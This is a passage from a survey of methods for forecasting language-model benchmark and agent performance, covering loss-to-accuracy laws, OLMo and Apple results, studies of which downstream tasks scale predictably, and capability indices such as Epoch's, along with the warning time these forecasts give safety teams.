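At the steepest point, a 1.4% error in a loss of 2.0 puts the accuracy forecast off by about 10 points. A slope like this is realistic, since the MMLU gap between Chinchilla and Gopher works out to 165 to 290 points per nat if the difference in their calculated losses accounts for the whole gap.

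The same error barely changes the predicted score near the top of the curve, where the curve is almost flat, and this probably helped Meta's forecast. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge in 2023, so a model of Llama 3's size was likely to end up in that flat region.

Bhagia and colleagues found an extreme example of small errors in predicted loss causing large errors in predicted accuracy when they replaced the task loss with one based on how the model divides probability among the options. When its true value was known, this loss predicted accuracy better than the task loss did. But it changes little as models improve, so a small error in forecasting it greatly alters the predicted accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a model with a loss of 0.69 is guessing, while one with a loss of 0.65 is right 83% of the time. On ARC Challenge, a 4.7% error in the predicted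 loss for the 13-billion-parameter model led to a 19.5% error in predicted accuracy. On MMLU, the accuracy forecasts were off by 9 and 10 points, compared with less than one point when they used the original task loss.

### Whether one step beats two

In Apple's test of both approaches on the same runs, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for two-step forecasts with an S-shaped second step. But the direct law also fitted the smaller runs more closely on average, so some of its advantage may come from a formula that suits the data better.

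Bhagia and colleagues reported the error of each step in the OLMo forecasts, which allows a direct check of the compounding argument. The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows how far off the accuracy forecast would have been if the first step had been perfect.

| Test | Error in the loss forecast | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
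|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors from the two steps compounded on ARC Challenge, where the full forecast was more than twice as far off as the second step alone. On Social IQa and PIQA, they partly cancelled. Errors in the loss also mattered less where the fitted curve was shallower. The curve for CommonsenseQA is about a fifth as steep as the one for HellaSwag, so an 11.7% error in the loss made the CommonsenseQA forecast only moderately worse. On average, the full forecast was off by 5.9%, and a perfect loss forecast would have reduced that only to 3.7%.

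Bhagia and colleagues also tried a one-step formula, which did worse than their two-step method. Its average error was above 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fit was so poor that the predicted score did not depend on model size. Their formula was very different from Apple's, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. It had seven constants, fitted to only the 16 finished models because it could not use the checkpoints. Apple fitted two constants to many more runs, all with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. A simple direct law looks like the better choice for a developer who can do many runs at one ratio. With few runs and varying ratios, the two-step method benefits from the extra data available to its second step. Apple tested its law over less than a factor of seven in compute, so it is unclear which approach is better for extrapolating as far as Meta and OpenAI tried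 to.

In the OLMo experiments, loss on ordinary web text (C4) often worked at least as well as the task loss. With C4 loss as the link between the two steps, the average errors for the two models were about 2.0 and 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 for the task loss. Most of the gain came from the two ARC tests, while the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag got worse. The forecasts of C4 loss were too low by 2.0% and 3.8%, which are ordinary errors for a loss forecast but larger than the 1.4% in the worked example.

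### Forecasts from the early part of a run

Two methods from 2026 use measurements from the target model's own early training. One is NeuNeu, the small neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that forecasts a run from its first fifth. It learned from 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text. Its error averaged two points but varied widely between tests. It was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

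NeuNeu's advantage over the usual S-shaped curve was largest on unfamiliar models. These included a model with a different architecture and models of up to 12 billion parameters, while the largest models in NeuNeu's training data had 1 billion. The S-shaped curve's error on these unfamiliar models was about four times its error on new runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu's error on 13 tasks was slightly lower when they were withheld from its training than when they were included. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

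The S-shaped curve used the true future loss, so all its errors came from converting loss to accuracy. Replacing it with a network that used only earlier accuracy scores produced about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement, and adding token probabilities produced the other 10%. When a model's own early scores are available, they seem to predict its later accuracy better than a perfect forecast of its average loss does.

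In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues built 80 measures of how closely a model's predictions follow worked solutions. Each measure combines one of ten statistics, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens. To test forecasting, they fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and compared the curves' predictions with the model's scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

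| Test | Error with proxy metric (points) | Error with web-text loss (points) | Error with compute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The curve takes the proxy metric's value as input, so a forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to predict that value. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the metrics themselves to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range over training. Both tests used runs of a single model size, and it is still unknown whether the same curves would carry over from small models to a large one.

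The metrics have also helped with choosing data before training. Patel and colleagues ranked 25 collections of text using tiny models that needed about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, and they ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly. Matching this accuracy with the tiny models' benchmark scores would have taken roughly 10,000 times as much compute. To rank finished reasoning models, however, they needed some of the models' scores on other benchmarks, and the best single metric varied by task.

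### How far the forecasts reached, and when they became public

| Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest run in the fit | Reported result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 times | On the curve; no figure for the error | Made early in training; published afterwards |
| GPT-4, HumanEval subset | At least 1,000 times | Accurate except on the easiest problems | Registered before training ended; published afterwards |
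| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times for likelihood; about 45 times for accuracy | Slightly too low | Published with the result |
| OLMo 2, eight tests | About 80 and 200 times | Average errors of 3.8 and 4.2 points | Published with the results |
| Apple, twelve tests | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points | Tested on finished runs |
| NeuNeu, 66 tasks | 5 times, within a run | Average error of 2.0 points | Tested on finished runs |
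| Proxy metrics, ten tests | 18 times, within a run | Average error of 2.4 points | Tested on a finished run |

A forecast's error depends on more than how far it extrapolates in compute. On ARC Challenge, Apple's direct law was off by 0.7 points over a short range and the OLMo ladder by more than 10 over a longer one, yet Meta reported only a slight miss over a far longer range. On HellaSwag, the OLMo forecasts were more accurate than Apple's despite extrapolating more than ten times as far. The target's position on the accuracy curve, the noise in the test and the choice of formula can all matter as much as the gap in compute. Within one model family and one test, though, extrapolating further usually increases the error, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with the Pythia models on GSM8K.

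The developers published all of these forecasts only after they knew the results. OpenAI came closest to a public forecast made in advance, because it registered its HumanEval predictions internally while GPT-4 was still training. It also said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Publishing afterwards lets even honest developers select what they report. A developer can try several benchmarks, formulas and loss measures and write about the combination that worked, and a forecast that failed badly may never appear in a technical report.

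The methods also differ in how much warning they could give. A developer can train a ladder of small models before the large run, using at most a few per cent of the large run's compute. NeuNeu's forecast would arrive on day 18 of a 90-day run. The OLMo forecasts for lettered multiple-choice questions, scaled to the same 90 days, would arrive between day 23 and day 44. A safety team that needs six months to build a safeguard would have to rely on forecasts from small models, but those forecasts have been tested mainly on questions that small models can already answer some of the time.

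## Forty-six tasks re-examined: how often downstream scaling laws hold

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so to learn how often such forecasts work, someone has to check many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using results from an earlier, more optimistic project. They found that only 18 of its 46 tasks improved predictably as loss fell.

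### Forecasting an average

In the earlier project, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the public text collections C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Many of the models were over-trained, meaning they were small for the amount of text they processed. Developers often over-train models despite the higher training cost because small models are cheaper to run.

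Their loss forecasts were very good. From runs totalling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they predicted the loss of an over-trained model that used 300 times as much compute, and were off by 0.7%. They then related the loss, L, to the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks:

average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted constants were ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. The average error falls from 60% at a loss of 3.0 to 49% at a loss of 2.5.

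Gadre and colleagues averaged over 17 of the 46 tasks, keeping a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had scored 10 points or more above chance. They then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from runs that used about a twentieth of its compute. The table shows how far off the predicted error rates were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
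|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecast for RedPajama missed an error rate of just under 50% by about 0.02 percentage points, a relative error of 0.05%. That must be partly luck, because the relative error grew to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. For C4, leaving that model out hardly affected the relative error for the average, but it greatly changed the errors for individual tasks. The relative error fell from 29% to 0.9% on ARC Easy and rose from 17% to 96% on OpenBookQA.

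### Why averages are steadier

Sampling error partly explains why the average is easier to predict than the individual scores. Some of the 17 tests are very small, including one with 32 questions, where a single extra correct answer raises the score by about three points. If each of the 17 scores had an independent random error of 4 points, their average would have an error of only about 1 point. Errors in the fitted curves also partly cancel, since the formula will overestimate scores on some tasks and underestimate them on others.

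Averaging also flattens the curve. A single test can go from near chance to near its maximum over a small range of loss, but different tests do this at different losses, so their average rises more gradually. At a loss of 2.5, the RedPajama formula has a slope of 26 points per nat, compared with 350 at the steepest point of the single-test example in the discussion of Llama 3 and OLMo. An error of 0.028 nats in the loss forecast would therefore change the predicted average by 0.7 points, compared with 10 points for that single test.

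Averaging does not cancel errors that all the tasks share, which may be why one missing model could spoil the RedPajama forecast. An average over tasks can also hide a sudden gain, as the average loss can. If a model goes from 10% to 61% on one of 17 tasks and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 3 points.

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on each of the 46 tasks against loss. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, as Gadre's formula implies. Eighteen tasks (39%) were predictable, and they sorted the other 28 into five groups. In the table, only the nonmonotonic example comes from their sorting of the 46 tasks. The other examples come from different models and show what each pattern looks like.

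| Pattern | What happens as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The score follows the fitted curve | CommonsenseQA, in the models of Magnusson and colleagues |
| Inverse | The score gets worse | Hindsight Neglect, in models before GPT-4 |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction, for instance rising and then falling | CommonsenseQA, in the models of Gadre and colleagues |
| Noisy | The score improves overall but jumps around | A single MMLU subject with about 100 questions |
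| Trendless | The score shows no clear direction | BoolQ, in the models of Magnusson and colleagues |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat and then climbs steeply in an S-shape | Adding four-digit numbers, in GPT-3 |

The breakthrough group contains the jumps that other researchers call emergent. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks can mislead a forecaster even more, because small models do show a trend, but in the wrong direction.

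The 39% figure describes these 46 tasks, not the chance that a forecast will work for some new ability. Lourie and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, without a numerical cut-off, so another reader might count differently. The tasks are also not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 53%.

The models were also small. The largest used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier run, and on 29 of the 46 tasks no model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Many of the small models therefore did little better than chance on those tasks. Small model size doesn't explain everything, since CommonsenseQA passed Gadre's filter and was still nonmonotonic.

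At least one of the irregular results may come from a faulty test. The software Gadre and colleagues used for some of their evaluations listed wrong answers as correct for Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their comparisons between laboratories.

The count also depends on the formula. An S-shaped curve can describe a breakthrough task once some models fall on its steep part. Bhagia's ladder used such a curve and came within about two points on HellaSwag, the task where Gadre's formula had its largest error. The direct law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* also worked on most of its twelve benchmarks. Poor tuning can hide a law too, as Lourie's later *Small-Scale Experiments* found for loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe downstream laws as unreliable "under current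 practice". They point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until better techniques made training routine, and the same may happen with forecasting scores.

### The choice of validation text

Lourie and colleagues showed that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between training sets. They plotted the scores of Gadre's models on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against loss on two different texts. As loss on C4 fell, models trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner than models trained on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, models trained on the two sets followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked far better when it was measured on code.

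The CoQA scores were the same in both plots, and only the horizontal axis changed. The likely cause is that C4 contains little code, while RedPajama contains a good deal. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code even if it is good at English. A RedPajama model with an equally high loss on code is much weaker, so it does worse on CoQA.

Because of this reversal, a statement such as "models with this loss can do this task" is incomplete unless we specify both the training text and the validation text. A developer could still find out which training set is better for CoQA by training one model on each with the same compute and comparing the scores.

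### The same task in two laboratories

Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a project in which Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text. Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints to plot them on the same axis as Gadre's models. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's models but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's. MMLU performance improved in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise.

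BoolQ showed a clearer trend in Gadre's models than in the DataDecide models, whose checkpoints covered too narrow a range of loss for any trend to be visible. The other differences are harder to explain because the projects varied several things at once, including the architecture, the prompts, the number of solved examples in each prompt and the answer format. Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA also offered fewer answer options, which raises the score a model gets by guessing.

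In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained each billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds. For some training sets, the standard deviation between these runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. A small experiment can rank two training sets correctly only if the difference between them is larger than this kind of noise.

Ranking the training sets by the average scores of models with 150 million parameters, which used about 2% of the target's compute, put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. Results from a single small size cannot show that one training set will overtake another at a larger scale, but the good results here suggest that such crossings caused few wrong decisions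 in this range.

Results again differed widely between tasks. Models trained with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the target models' compute could rank training sets usefully on ARC Easy. On BoolQ, the rankings were hardly better than guessing until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained copies of the target models.

### Whether past gains predict the next one

Outsiders often have far less data than either project did. A company may publish scores for three sizes of a model, and a forecaster might hope that a task that improved quickly from the first size to the second will improve quickly again. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one.

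The correlation was close to zero almost every time. It was zero for Gopher on both BIG-bench and the MMLU subjects, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM's step from 62 to 540 billion parameters, the earlier gain explained 4% of the variation. Converting the Gopher percentages to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, did not strengthen the correlation.

But zero is not the right baseline. The medium model's score is part of both gains. If random error makes it too high, the first gain looks too large and the second looks too small, so noise alone makes the correlation negative. Suppose that every task has its own true gain, the same in both steps, and that these gains have a variance of v across tasks. If each measured score also has an independent random error with a variance of s², the expected correlation is

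correlation = (v − s²) / (v + 2s²)

When the tasks do not differ in their true gains, v is zero and the correlation is −0.5. When v equals s², the correlation is zero, even though each task's true gain repeats perfectly. A correlation of zero therefore does not rule out a real pattern about as large as the noise.

The post considers this effect but draws a different conclusion. It reasonably objects that very noisy scores should have made the correlations negative, as they were among the smallest Gopher models, and that noise and a real pattern seemed unlikely to cancel out each time. A commenter suggested an explanation that does not need an exact balance. If most tasks go from near chance to a plateau within a single step between model sizes, a gain in one step is little help in predicting the next. Three model sizes per family are too few to settle which explanation is right. Under either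 one, a forecaster with three published scores per task would struggle to predict the next score.

### Equal loss, equal ability

There is also good evidence for a close link between loss and ability. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to see what changes the relationship between loss on ordinary text and loss on test answers. Changing the training text changed this relationship substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference, and changing model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost none.

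The most striking comparison is between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. The Pile is another public collection of text, used here without its copyrighted parts. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers.

| Training text | Model | Loss on held-out training text | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | MMLU |
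|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Models with the same training text match closely on HellaSwag and fairly closely on the other tests, although the gap on ARC Easy reaches 0.46. Changing the training text has a much larger effect. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on their own text, but their MMLU loss is about twice that of the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

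These figures measure loss rather than benchmark scores. On ARC Challenge, Mamba's loss followed the fitted curve while its accuracy never rose above chance. The measurements therefore don't support a claim of "equal ability." Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that some training methods, such as gradually adding layers to a smaller model, might break the pattern.

Loss can even carry over between training sets, with some adjustment. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six collections, ranging from educational web pages to computer code. For models of the same size that had processed the same number of tokens, they related the loss on one collection, L₀, to the loss on another, L₁:

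L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted. The curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much compute. A developer who has a scaling law for one collection can use this formula to get a law for a new one from eight small runs. Averaged over the starting collections, the translated laws explained about 99% of the variation in loss. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 98%.

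The method was less accurate on test questions. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used it to predict a large model's loss on the correct answers, the average error was 1.6% for HellaSwag but 10.2% for ARC Easy. They also tried to predict accuracy from training loss. Like Gadre and colleagues, they could fit an average fairly well, here over seven tasks, but some single-task curves were systematically wrong. A power law predicts more and more errors as loss rises, but a model that guesses cannot do worse than chance on average. Letting the curve level off at chance improved the fits for HellaSwag and MMLU but may have worsened those for other tasks.

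The results of Mayilvahanan and Lourie are compatible because two models trained on the same text can be at the same point on a task's curve whatever its shape. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this link between loss and capability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and notes that it holds even when nobody can predict the capabilities. The paper relies on it to compare two places for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a workable range. It finds that placing them before the main computations of each block gives a lower loss as models grow. If both designs are trained on the same text, the one with the lower loss should also be more capable in general, so a developer can choose it without knowing what either model will be able to do.

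A safety team needs to know at what loss a particular ability appears. Suppose a developer's best model has reached a loss of 2.00, and the developer correctly forecasts that its next model will reach 1.90. The correspondence between loss and ability implies that any other model trained on the same text to a loss of 1.90 would have much the same abilities. If no such model exists yet, the team can't test one and has to extrapolate performance on each dangerous task from models with higher loss.

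## Predicting agents from public benchmarks and capability indices

Forecasters outside the AI companies cannot train a series of small models of increasing size, and most leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. But they can look up how hundreds of finished models scored on public benchmarks. Researchers have used these scores to predict how well models will work as agents, and have combined scores from many benchmarks into one capability index.

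### From public scores to a new task

Training compute is a poor predictor of ability across model families. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU. Microsoft's Phi-2 scores 58% with about a seventeenth of the training compute, not counting the compute used to generate its synthetic training text. These figures come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which proposes a way around the problem.

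"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyses the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures how the models differ, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component is close to a general average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three account for about 97% of the variation.

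Within a family, each component, S, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. An S-shaped curve then connects the three components to the score on the target task:

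score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Because these last constants are the same for every model, the forecaster can fit the curve to dozens of models instead of the three to five that a single family usually provides. A forecaster who knows a model's benchmark scores can also skip the compute equation, so the method works for models such as GPT-4 whose compute is secret.

### How Ruan and colleagues tested the method

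Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested it on the other 30. They used four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the 47 models were already near perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made those tests harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value. The scores followed smooth curves, and curves fitted to the weaker models often predicted where the stronger ones would start to succeed. Forecasts from compute alone had much larger errors.

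The agent test used overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. It held out the top tenth of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Fits to the weaker models predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the best of the weaker models was more than 10 points behind, but this tested the method on only two models. The coding benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both fits, so programming skill seems to matter for agents in general.

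Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. This test is stronger evidence than most of the developers' forecasts, because the predictions were public before the models came out. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, although those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

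However, the method predicts how a model will do as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, which are available only after training. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, someone must first forecast those scores. For harder tests, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, Ruan and colleagues also had to add stronger models to the fit, because too few of the weak ones did noticeably better than chance.

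Average scores are easier for outsiders to predict too. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related BIG-bench results to the training compute of public models from several families. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Owen could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues found much the same pattern in models they had trained themselves.

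### Six methods for forecasting the best model

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict how well the best available model would do on a given date. They used either training compute or release date to predict the benchmark score directly, or to predict a measure of general capability that they then converted into a score. The two measures were Ruan's first component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. On the usual Elo scale, people prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

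To test the six combinations, they sorted 38 public models by release date into four groups, fitted each combination to the earlier groups and predicted the next group. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error, in percentage points, for the best models on six benchmarks.

| Measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
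| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods start from a model's release date. Developers get very good results from compute, but an outsider's models come from many families, and the release date reflects better techniques as well as more compute. These forecasts work only if the trend continues. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

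### Dated forecasts for three agent benchmarks

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software, Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline.

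An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands. Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models with a simple scaffold that provided two command shells and a file editor and allowed 50 messages, a setup they call low elicitation. Their high-elicitation forecasts also used the best results on public leaderboards, where developers had tuned the scaffold to the benchmark or let the model make several attempts. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models.

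| | SWE-Bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the low-elicitation data | 34% | 20% | 0.51 |
| Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | 66% | none |
| Target score | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Forecast date for the target | March 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 to April 2029 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

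The target dates assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench.

The Elo rating predicts agent performance only roughly, because it is based on people's comparisons of chat answers, which measure something different from the ability to repair software. In the data behind these forecasts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1285 and 1284), but with the same scaffold GPT-4o fixed 21% of the SWE-Bench bugs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33%. o1-mini had a higher rating than either but fixed 18%.

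The technology news site Claw Times reports that Google DeepMind published a SWE-Bench score of 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one attempt per problem. That is 6 points below the high-elicitation forecast of 87% and 27 above the low-elicitation one. The benchmark has 500 problems, so sampling error alone would be about 3.5 points either way. Claw Times dates the launch of the Gemini 3 family to April 2026, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Gemini 3 Pro to November 2025. Other models may also have scored higher. The score suggests that the 87% forecast was somewhat too high, but it is weak evidence about the best score in January, and it covers only one of the three benchmarks.

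The SWE-Bench forecast was too high, even though Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were fitted mostly to models from before the shift to long reasoning. One possible explanation is that their SWE-Bench curve levels off at 100%, while real scores would level off earlier if some of the problems are faulty.

### How much the scaffold matters

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The model was the same in both cases, and the 29-point difference is nearly as large as the 33-point gap between the low- and high-elicitation forecasts for January 2026. The high-elicitation forecast reaches 90% in March 2026, almost two years before the low-elicitation forecast does in January 2028.

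These figures don't separate the effect of better tools from that of extra inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. The best public agents often used both. On Cybench the two forecasts differ by only 11 points, probably because few people had tried to get the most out of models on that test. A high-elicitation forecast for a less popular security test could easily be too low for the same reason.

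The intervals in the table are also so wide that they are hard to plan around. The RE-Bench interval begins in August 2025, six months after the forecast came out, and ends nearly eight years later. A safety team that needed six months to prepare for an agent as good as human experts, and wanted to be almost certain of being ready, would have had to start immediately, even though the agent might not arrive until 2033.

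### One scale for models and benchmarks

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is better, and the next generation is tested on harder benchmarks for which older models have no scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using models that were tested on several of them. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and a model tested only on the first can then be compared with a model tested only on the second.

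The index uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

In the method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability, depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply once a model is good enough. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula fits the known scores.

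The formula depends only on differences in capability, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's results from December 2025 give all other models an interval as well as a score. Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points, with an interval of 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2 had 152, with an interval of 149 to 157, so one could not tell with confidence from the index which was better. Some older models have much wider intervals. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had 119 points, with an interval of 94 to 125.

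Even a few points of uncertainty can matter a great deal for a particular benchmark. The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140.

| Capability index | Score with a slope of 0.1 | Score with a slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 137 | 43% | 29% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 143 | 57% | 71% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% |

A forecast of 140, give or take 3 points, implies a score of 43% to 57% on the first benchmark and 29% to 71% on the second. Small errors in loss turned into large errors in accuracy in the same way.

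A single number is useful because most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and says it uses one mainly for simplicity.

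### The change of pace in April 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before. The best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, when the pace increased by 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, also sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

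The table of scores allows a rough estimate of how late a forecast based on the old pace would have been. GPT-4 Turbo led with 127 points in April 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 16.6 points a year. If the old pace was slower by a factor of 1.9, extending it from April 2024 would have given only about 141 points for November 2025. OpenAI's o1 had already passed that level eleven months earlier, in December 2024. A team that relied on the forecast and allowed six months to build a safeguard would have started after o1 was out.

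On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.3, the old trend would have given a forecast score of about 25% for November 2025, but a model with 154 points would have scored about 94%.

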